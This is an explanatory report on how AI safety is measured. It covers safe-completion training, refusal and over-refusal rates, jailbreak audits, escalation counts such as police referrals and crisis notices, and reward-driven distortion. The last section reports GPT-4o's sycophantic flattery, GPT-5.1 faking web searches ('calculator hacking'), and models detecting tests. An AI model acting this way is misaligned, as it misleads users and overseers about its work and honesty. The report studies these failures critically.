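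The new method, "safe-completion" training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a general answer without operational detail, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests an alternative, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a reward score steers it toward the better ones. Under the old method the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Under the new one, two scorers rate each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 if it seriously breaks it, and something in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers a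 useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here is how that might work if someone asked the gas supplier's assistant how people tamper with meters. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explains the dangers and how to report tampering | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

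Because the scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns very little.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Now it should refuse if its answer would make it materially easier to do harm. For example, it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. If a user says outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

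*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only what the model says when it refuses, leaving the decision about when to refuse unchanged.

### What OpenAI compared

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two ways. They ran a controlled experiment on two versions of a small model that differed only in which training they received. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which were both available to users but differed in many ways besides this training.

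Automated graders scored the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written each answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human reviewers' judgments | Controlled experiment: refusal training | Controlled experiment: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
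|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this model was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower in the controlled experiment, and half as large for GPT-5 as for o3.

Automated grading showed larger differences between o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on "dual-use" requests, which could have a good or bad purpose, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safety improved on dual-use requests and stayed about the same on other requests. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

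The controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because GPT-5 was more capable and might have been safer anyway. The experiment suggests that safe-completion training made answers much more helpful and slightly safer. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the human reviewers, who had no policy to follow, reached a similar conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how serious the remaining failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, they rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

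That percentage could fall without any reduction in serious harm. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers and four are serious, the share is 40%. If it gives 30 more that are all trivial, the share drops to 10%, although there are still four serious ones. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues also measure serious failures as a share of all answers for their main set of prompts, and that share fell too.

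### What the new measure could reward wrongly

Some gains on the grader's four-point helpfulness scale are easy to make. A plain refusal scores 1, and an answer that gives no direct help but educates the user about safety scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point on every request it refuses by adding the same paragraph about risks. Reviewers preferred the new answers, which suggests that those answers contained more than that, but a company that copied the scale could easily end up with an assistant that lectures people.

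Vague answers to harmless questions would be a bigger problem for the gas supplier. Suppose its assistant stops refusing to explain how to reset a prepayment meter and, in all 300 cases, tells customers that meters vary and they should read the manual. Its over-refusal rate falls from 1.2% to zero, but the 300 customers still can't reset their meters. A company that counted only refusals would miss this. OpenAI's tests offer some protection because they score helpfulness separately for harmless requests, and the controlled experiment found a small gain in that score.

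In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give any figures, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. That is safer than o3's full answer, but licensed professionals with honest questions may get less help than before.

Multiplying the two scores also lets a model trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. In the meter example, suppose a more detailed answer breaks the policy slightly and scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.72, higher than the 0.6 for the answer that fully complies. In general, a slightly unsafe answer earns a higher reward if it gains proportionally more in helpfulness than it loses in safety. In the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues saw a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, and they think the extra failures were probably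 mild. This incentive would produce mild failures, though they could have other causes.

The graders also score one answer at a time, so someone could ask for a dangerous procedure in ten parts, each general enough to pass, and combine the answers. Because the graders are AI models, training will also reward any unsafe answers they fail to detect.

### What the system cards of late 2026 report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses "safe completion rate" as its primary metric for difficult requests. This is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions do not break OpenAI's policies. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also has a section called "Safe Completions".

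Despite its name, this rate measures only safety and not helpfulness, as the old harmful-only test did, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore pairs it with a chart that plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely to add excessive or judgmental warnings, which a count of refusals would not measure.

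Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because each uses its own prompts, policies and graders. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

These scores also do not show how often users receive harmful answers. OpenAI built its main test from cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had scored almost perfectly on an easier test. It states that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. A company has to sample live conversations to measure how often harmful answers occur in normal use.

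Choosing test cases this way can also overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 5% of requests, but not the same ones. On a test made up entirely of the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one could score about 95%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's test is less extreme, but some of a new model's improvement on it could come from this effect.

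Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, have the same problem. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older models also did worse on a fixed set of attacks in the system card, which OpenAI says it expected because it had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models. Half of those attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so practice on the same attacks doesn't fully explain Astra's high score. All of these requests were harmful, so the results don't measure how many legitimate security researchers Astra turned away.

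Another of OpenAI's tests gives an attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. This is much stricter than scoring each attempt separately, and more realistic for a determined attacker. If each attempt were independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

### The bare model and the full product

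OpenAI ran its main tests on GPT-6 Astra without the filters used in ChatGPT, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. One system card can therefore contain both scores for the model alone and scores for the model with some or all of its safeguards.

The safeguards outside the model include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and can block them. They usually make a product safer than the bare model, but they can also block harmless requests that the model would have answered. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers need test results from before and after a company adds its safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the argument, explains that the earlier tests show what a model can do and the later ones show whether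 the protections work.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested several versions of an OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening, but an early version rarely refused when the classifiers were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the full product, it would have recorded a perfect score without learning that the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals.

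Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to measure what the extra layers add. They ran 420 multi-message attacks on chatbots from four companies. Where they could, they tested both the consumer app and the API, which other developers use to build on a model and which usually has fewer safeguards.

| Company | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the consumer app |
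|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 62% | 38% |
| Google (Gemini) | 62% | 67% |
| Meta | No public API | 5% |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave in to 2% of attacks through the API. ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. So Steel and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra safeguards or the different models explain the gap. Gemini's app appears to have added almost no protection against these attacks.

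Steel and colleagues chose not to measure over-refusal. They argue that companies already have a commercial reason to avoid it, because users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, whereas a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. This is a fair reason for a regulator to concentrate on harmful answers, but it applies less well to a benefits office or a gas supplier, whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. Leaving out over-refusal also makes Meta's 5% hard to judge, because Meta's app uses a classifier that blocks requests before the model can answer. The audit calls this classifier blunt, and nobody counted how many harmless requests it blocks.

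Anthropic sells one model under two names, which offers a rare chance to see how safeguards affect performance. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo notes that the previous version of Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, and attributes the gap to unrelated tasks triggering the cybersecurity safeguards.

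Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution", though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so an over-refusal rate from those tests would presumably not count harmless requests that only Fable's extra classifiers block.

Some safeguards don't produce a refusal. In July, according to paddo, a classifier was passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, without making this clear to users. The same post reports that in Anthropic's later attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack got its answer from the fallback model. A score for the main model alone would have missed these attacks.

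Anthropic had also given Fable 5 safeguards that reduced its help on certain requests without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the apology in which the company called this "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. Visible safeguards are easier for attackers to study, so Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests while it improved those safeguards. Making the safeguards visible would therefore raise the refusal rate, both by adding false alarms and by revealing existing restrictions.

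A company that builds on another developer's model may not get all the protections in that developer's own products. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt for claude.ai, its own chat service, while it worked on training later models to respond better. A gas supplier using either model through the API would have to write its own instructions for those conversations and test whether they worked.

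## What do counts of escalated cases show about people at risk?

A count of escalated cases measures how often a company acted. It is a poor guide to how many people were in danger because it also depends on what the company's software looks for, how sure its staff must be before they report someone, and how many reviewers it employs. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it had estimated that over a million people a week expressed suicidal intent to ChatGPT. Few of those people would be counted in the reports, because OpenAI's policy on police reports concerns threats to others.

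### The path of a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles a conversation that may involve violence:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Some of it compares files with a list of known illegal images, and some uses AI models to judge what a conversation means.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation, along with the messages around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
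3. Staff investigate the most serious cases in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most bans stay between OpenAI and the user, who can appeal.

OpenAI handles suicidal users differently. ChatGPT refers them to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, without waiting for a reviewer. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get an email, text or phone notification if the software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. The alert gives only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe and leaves out the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

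A company could publish separate counts of flags, bans, helpline messages, parental alerts and police reports. One person might appear in all of them while another in equal danger appears in none.

### One count with four causes

Suppose a chat service has a million users in a month, and 100 of them are seriously planning to hurt someone. Its software flags 60 of them, along with 1,000 harmless users, such as crime novelists and people who are furious with their boss. Reviewers have time to read half of the flagged conversations. Of the users whose conversations they read, they report 80% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones to the police.

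police reports = (100 × 60% × 50% × 80%) + (1,000 × 50% × 2%) = 24 + 10 = 34

Each of the other rows below changes one part of that calculation.

| What changes | Police reports | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 24 | 10 | 76 |
| 200 users plan violence instead of 100 | 58 | 48 | 10 | 152 |
| Software flags 90% of dangerous users | 46 | 36 | 10 | 64 |
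| Reviewers report 90% of dangerous users and 6% of harmless ones | 57 | 27 | 30 | 73 |
| Reviewers have time to read every flag | 68 | 48 | 20 | 52 |

The count rises in every case. It reaches 58 when the number of would-be attackers doubles and 57 when reviewers lower their threshold. An outsider who saw only the totals could not tell whether there were twice as many would-be attackers that month or the police had heard about 20 more harmless people.

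A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The service would make 22 reports if only 50 users were planning violence, and 17 if there were still 100 but the company had dismissed half its reviewers. The company could present either number as evidence that its users had become safer.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it for human review. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

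OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave this history in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). The software had found the account and someone had reviewed it, but the case stopped at the threshold for a police report. It would still have counted as a success in a tally of banned accounts.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened the criteria in 2025, before the shooting, although people often describe the change as coming after it.

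If it did, staff could have applied the new criteria to old bans before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether they had. Rechecking old cases would also help with measurement. A company that applied both the old and new thresholds to the same three months would know how much of any later rise came from changing its own rules.

Nobody can tell from the letter whether a police report would have prevented the shooting. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police would have needed grounds to act on the report.

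The ban did not keep the person off ChatGPT either. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for spotting returning users had missed, and shared it with the police. If the system had caught the account, OpenAI would have recorded another ban, so one person who keeps returning can raise the ban count and make enforcement look more active.

O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds. Any of these could raise the number of police reports even if the number of users planning violence stayed the same. English ambulance trusts had similar freedom to decide which calls counted as life-threatening, which also made their figures hard to compare.

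### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI announced the figure of more than 200 referrals on October 30, 2026. It works out at a little over two a day. As Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out, OpenAI did not give:

- the countries or agencies that received the referrals
- the number that concerned threats to particular people
- the number that led to arrests or charges
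- a total for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations they came from

An earlier total would help only if OpenAI had used the same criteria in both periods. The outcomes matter more, because without them nobody can estimate how many of the 200 people were harmless.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

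His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read the whole exchange. The referral in the Brazilian case may well have protected a child, but the case is contested. It also probably falls outside the count it is meant to support, because counting back 54 days from August 13 puts the start of his detention around June 20, before the third quarter began.

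OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will describe how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to any particular metric. Rijo notes that it has not promised referral counts by country or the numbers of bans or chats that ended automatically.

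Changes to ChatGPT will make even a detailed report harder to interpret. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new safeguard that lets ChatGPT end a chat when a user appears fixated on violence. OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several such endings. The safeguard could calm some users, but it could also end a conversation before the user reveals a plan. Reviewers would then have less evidence, and referrals could fall while the danger stayed the same.

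Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with a linked account when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Some families may deal with a threat themselves as a result, and a count of police referrals would not include what they did.

### Child-safety reports

OpenAI files far more reports about child abuse than about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child abuse reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that reviews them and passes them to the police.

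The two counts differ so much partly because US law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation, whereas OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. Reviewing a threat also requires predicting what someone will do, while an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime.

Child-safety reports have risen steeply. OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025, and the 2026 figure is 69% higher. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the 2025 figure was 80 times the figure from a year earlier, which implies about 940 reports in the first half of 2024. More abuse could explain some of the rise, but so could more users, new ways to upload images, and better detection. The totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

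They also can't show how many abusers or children were involved. In notes published with the 2025 figures, OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image. It also counts supplementary reports, which add information about the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse of a child. If staff report one abuser's three accounts and then send two supplements, that person adds five to the total. Thorough investigation therefore raises the count, which is a good reason not to hold a high number against a company.

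The total may soon rise again for a similar reason. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse material. If the tool works and OpenAI uses it on its own products, it should find cases that the company used to miss.

The transparency page also lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and several hundred ordinary ones. The authorities approached OpenAI in those cases, so the requests do not belong in a count of dangers that OpenAI found.

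### A million users a week

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 come closer to measuring how many people are at risk. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent, 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. These groups may overlap.

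ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (Edwards, 2025) gives a similar total.

These are estimates of prevalence, so they do not depend on whether anyone escalated a case. A company that halved its review team would not lower them.

OpenAI's weekly estimates depend on how well its software recognizes distress, and even a small error rate matters when the condition is this rare. If the method wrongly counted one in every thousand users who weren't at risk, it would add about 800,000 people, equal to two-thirds of the suicide estimate. A company can correct for this if it knows how often its method is wrong. Weekly figures also can't be added together to get a yearly total, because the same person may be suicidal for many weeks. Nor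 can they show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people already in distress may turn to it for help.

Even a rough estimate is a large improvement on what OpenAI knew at the start of 2025. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If a chart rose from zero detected cases in early 2025 to a million users a week in October, much of the apparent epidemic would be due to OpenAI having started to look for cases.

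### Alerts that parents did not get

*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, Los Angeles Times, October 2026) covered a report that the parental alerts had not worked as intended. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT around the same time.

A count of alerts would not have revealed this failure, because it includes only the alerts that OpenAI sent. A tester who stages conversations knows how many alerts should arrive. If 40 staged conversations each call for an alert and parents receive ten, the system has missed three-quarters of them, which is just as worrying however many alerts OpenAI sent to other families. But a tester may write about suicide more or less directly than a teenager would, so staged conversations may not match real ones.

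The number of alerts also depends on how many families have linked their accounts. If twice as many parents did so, the count could double with no change in how teenagers felt. Teenagers whose parents have never heard of the feature, or who use a separate, unlinked account, can't add to the count.

### Too few reviewers

In August 2025 OpenAI described the people who review threats against others as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to go through.

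When reviewers can't read every flagged conversation, more sensitive software can lead them to report fewer dangerous users. In the invented chat service, reviewers read 530 of the 1,060 flagged conversations. Suppose the company adjusts its software to flag 90 of the 100 dangerous users instead of 60, but the number of harmless users it flags rises from 1,000 to 3,000. Reviewers can still read only 530 conversations, now about 17% of those flagged. If they pick at random, they will read about 15 conversations from dangerous users and report 12 of those users, half as many as before. The total number of police reports drops from 34 to about 23.

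A sensible company would review the most alarming conversations first, which would avoid some of this loss. The amount avoided depends on how well the software can rank conversations by danger. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that judging danger is hard even for people.

A report made after ten days also adds as much to the count as one made within ten minutes. A company could publish the count together with the time between a flag and a decision. If managers turned that time into a target, though, reviewers would have a reason to deal with the easy cases first and leave the long, confusing conversations for later.

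### California's count

California will soon publish figures of this kind for many companies. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a law better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so the gas supplier would have nothing to report.

Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures. The office will post the data online.

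An earlier version of Senator Steve Padilla's bill, amended on July 3, 2025, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. It would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzed that version for a hearing on July 8. By the time the governor signed the bill on October 13, the Legislature had replaced both counts with the number of crisis notices and removed the audits.

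| | Bill in July 2025 | Law in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' suicidal thoughts | Number of times the operator detected them | No count in the report |
| Chatbot raising suicide | Number of times | No count in the report |
| Crisis notices | No count in the report | Number issued in the previous year |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |

Free-speech concerns may have influenced the change. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 15, warned that requiring the two counts might unconstitutionally compel companies to speak. It cited a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media platforms report how they handled controversial content. A count of notices that the law requires may have seemed easier to defend. But the analysis came before the change, so it can't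 show why legislators made it.

The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the annual report to the number of notices and descriptions of procedures. An operator could therefore measure suicidal thoughts carefully, and the state would not receive the results.

The published number could mislead. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first shows a crisis notice in 900 of them and in no other conversations. The second shows it in only 500 of them, but also in 10,000 harmless conversations, because its software reacts to the word "die". California would publish 900 for the first operator and 10,500 for the second. The second would appear to do almost 12 times as much to help people, although it missed half of the conversations that needed the notice.

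The July version would not have fixed this. An operator issues a notice when its software detects suicidal thoughts, so the detection counts would also have been about 900 and 10,500. If the law had required both numbers, a gap between them would have exposed an operator that detected distress and then did nothing. Neither number would include the 500 people the second operator's software missed. An independent auditor who read some of the conversations might have found them, so removing the audits was probably a bigger loss than changing the count.

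The July version also counted how often a chatbot brought up suicide. Legislators had good reason to want to know when a chatbot introduces the idea to someone who had not mentioned it. But the count would also have included chatbots that asked people directly whether they were thinking about killing themselves, as counselors often do. Operators could have lowered the number by training their chatbots never to ask.

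### What each count would reward

Some people will see a high count of escalated cases as evidence of a vigilant company and others as evidence of a dangerous product, so it's often unclear whether the public wants the count to be high or low. A company could raise or lower it to satisfy either group without protecting anyone.

| Count | Easy way to raise it | Easy way to lower it |
|---|---|---|
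| Accounts banned | Ban people for trivial violations | Stop looking for banned users who return |
| Police referrals | Report weak cases | Wait until a user names a target and a date |
| Child-safety reports | File a separate report for each copy of an image | Search less thoroughly |
| Parental alerts | Alert parents whenever a teenager sounds sad | Make accounts harder to link |
| Crisis notices | Show a helpline number in every chat | Show it only if the user types "suicide" |
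| Detected suicidal thoughts | Flag single words | Flag only explicit plans |

These are predictions based on companies' incentives, and public evidence doesn't show whether any company has responded this way. Some of the responses would conflict with the law. SB 243 requires a notice whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and an operator that waited for one particular word before showing it could be sued by someone who was harmed.

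The responses also differ in how much harm they do when they are unnecessary. Showing people a helpline number they don't need annoys them and may lead them to ignore it, while an unnecessary police referral can get someone detained.

### Objections to reporting more people

Many users objected when they learned in August 2025 that OpenAI scans conversations and may report them to the police. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as "incensed". Storyboard18 reported that critics feared "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone could try to cause this by typing threats into another person's account.

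The arithmetic supports the worry about false alarms. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in every million of its 800 million weekly users, it would make 800 mistaken reports, about four times the number of referrals it announced for a whole quarter. The total of a little over 200 suggests that OpenAI's threshold is still high. That total doesn't show whether the threshold is right, because nobody outside the company knows how many of those referrals were mistakes or how many dangerous people it missed. In the invented chat service, lowering the threshold meant reporting 20 more harmless people to catch three more dangerous ones. Some people would accept that trade after Tumbler Ridge and others would not, but they would need both numbers to decide.

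Privacy also affects safety directly. A person who fears that ChatGPT will call the police may stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then it can't offer them a helpline or try to calm them down. The company's counts of escalated cases would also fall. A teenager with an abusive parent has a particular reason to keep quiet if an alert might go to that parent.

These objections are much stronger against police reports than against helpline messages, which reveal nothing to anyone else. A company could reasonably set a low threshold for showing a helpline number, a higher one for alerting a parent and the highest for calling the police. OpenAI's policies roughly follow this order, but its published safeguards against mistakes don't get stronger as the action gets more serious. A user can appeal a ban, and OpenAI could use the number of successful appeals to estimate how often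 it bans people wrongly, but someone it reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

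## Can the assistant itself distort the numbers it is judged by?

Training can raise an assistant's score on a metric without improving what the metric is meant to measure, even if nobody at the company cheats. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, and it thinks training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings was one cause. Newer models also often detect that they are being tested, so their safety scores may be a poor guide to how they behave with real users.

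### How a score becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns from good example answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it towards answers that earn the highest reward, as in safe-completion training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

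Training can lead an assistant to exploit a loophole without anyone deciding to, whereas a hospital manager who games a target has to notice the loophole and decide to use it. If flattering answers happen to score slightly higher, each training adjustment makes flattery slightly more common.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a customer tells the gas supplier's assistant that their meter is obviously faulty and they will stop paying. An honest answer explains how to get the meter tested and warns that unpaid bills will become a debt, while an agreeable answer tells the customer they are right not to pay. The scores in this example are invented.

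| Answer | Accuracy | User approval | Reward if accuracy counts for 90% | Reward if accuracy counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Agreeable | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Training favors the agreeable answer when accuracy counts for less than 62.5% of the reward. The developers may have added the approval score only because they wanted to listen to customers.

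### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on ChatGPT emotionally.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it says that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on May 2, is more detailed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other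 changes.

Before the release, OpenAI had checked the update in three ways:

- Its offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

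OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them in a trial, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers, whose check was the only one that did not depend on a number, came closest to finding the problem.

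OpenAI concluded after two days of monitoring that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules for releasing models. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI had used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, deception, unreliability and personality problems can also block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

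Giving testers more say can delay good updates, because testers will sometimes object to a harmless change of tone. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a short delay would probably have done much less harm than the mistake did.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, learned to fake work because of a faulty reward. OpenAI blamed a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", according to a passage from its original account quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The model learned to open its browser tool, use it to do arithmetic, and then behave as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking", and it made up most of the deceptive behavior the company found in GPT-5.1 after release.

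The arithmetic may well have been right, but the behavior is still harmful because a user who thinks the assistant has looked something up will probably trust the answer more. If the gas supplier tracked the share of answers for which its assistant had used the web, calculator hacking would raise that number without giving customers any more information.

OpenAI measures behavior like this by having another AI model grade a sample of real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. The grader can also read the reasoning the model writes before answering, which helps show whether the model meant to search for anything. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 models they studied. They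 also found that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's answers to stored conversations would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but they ran the audit afterwards, and catching one fairly common behavior is weak evidence that it would catch rarer ones.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave GPT-5.1 public conversations that people had held with older models in 2023 and 2024. Calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in live use, so the behavior evidently came from the model itself.

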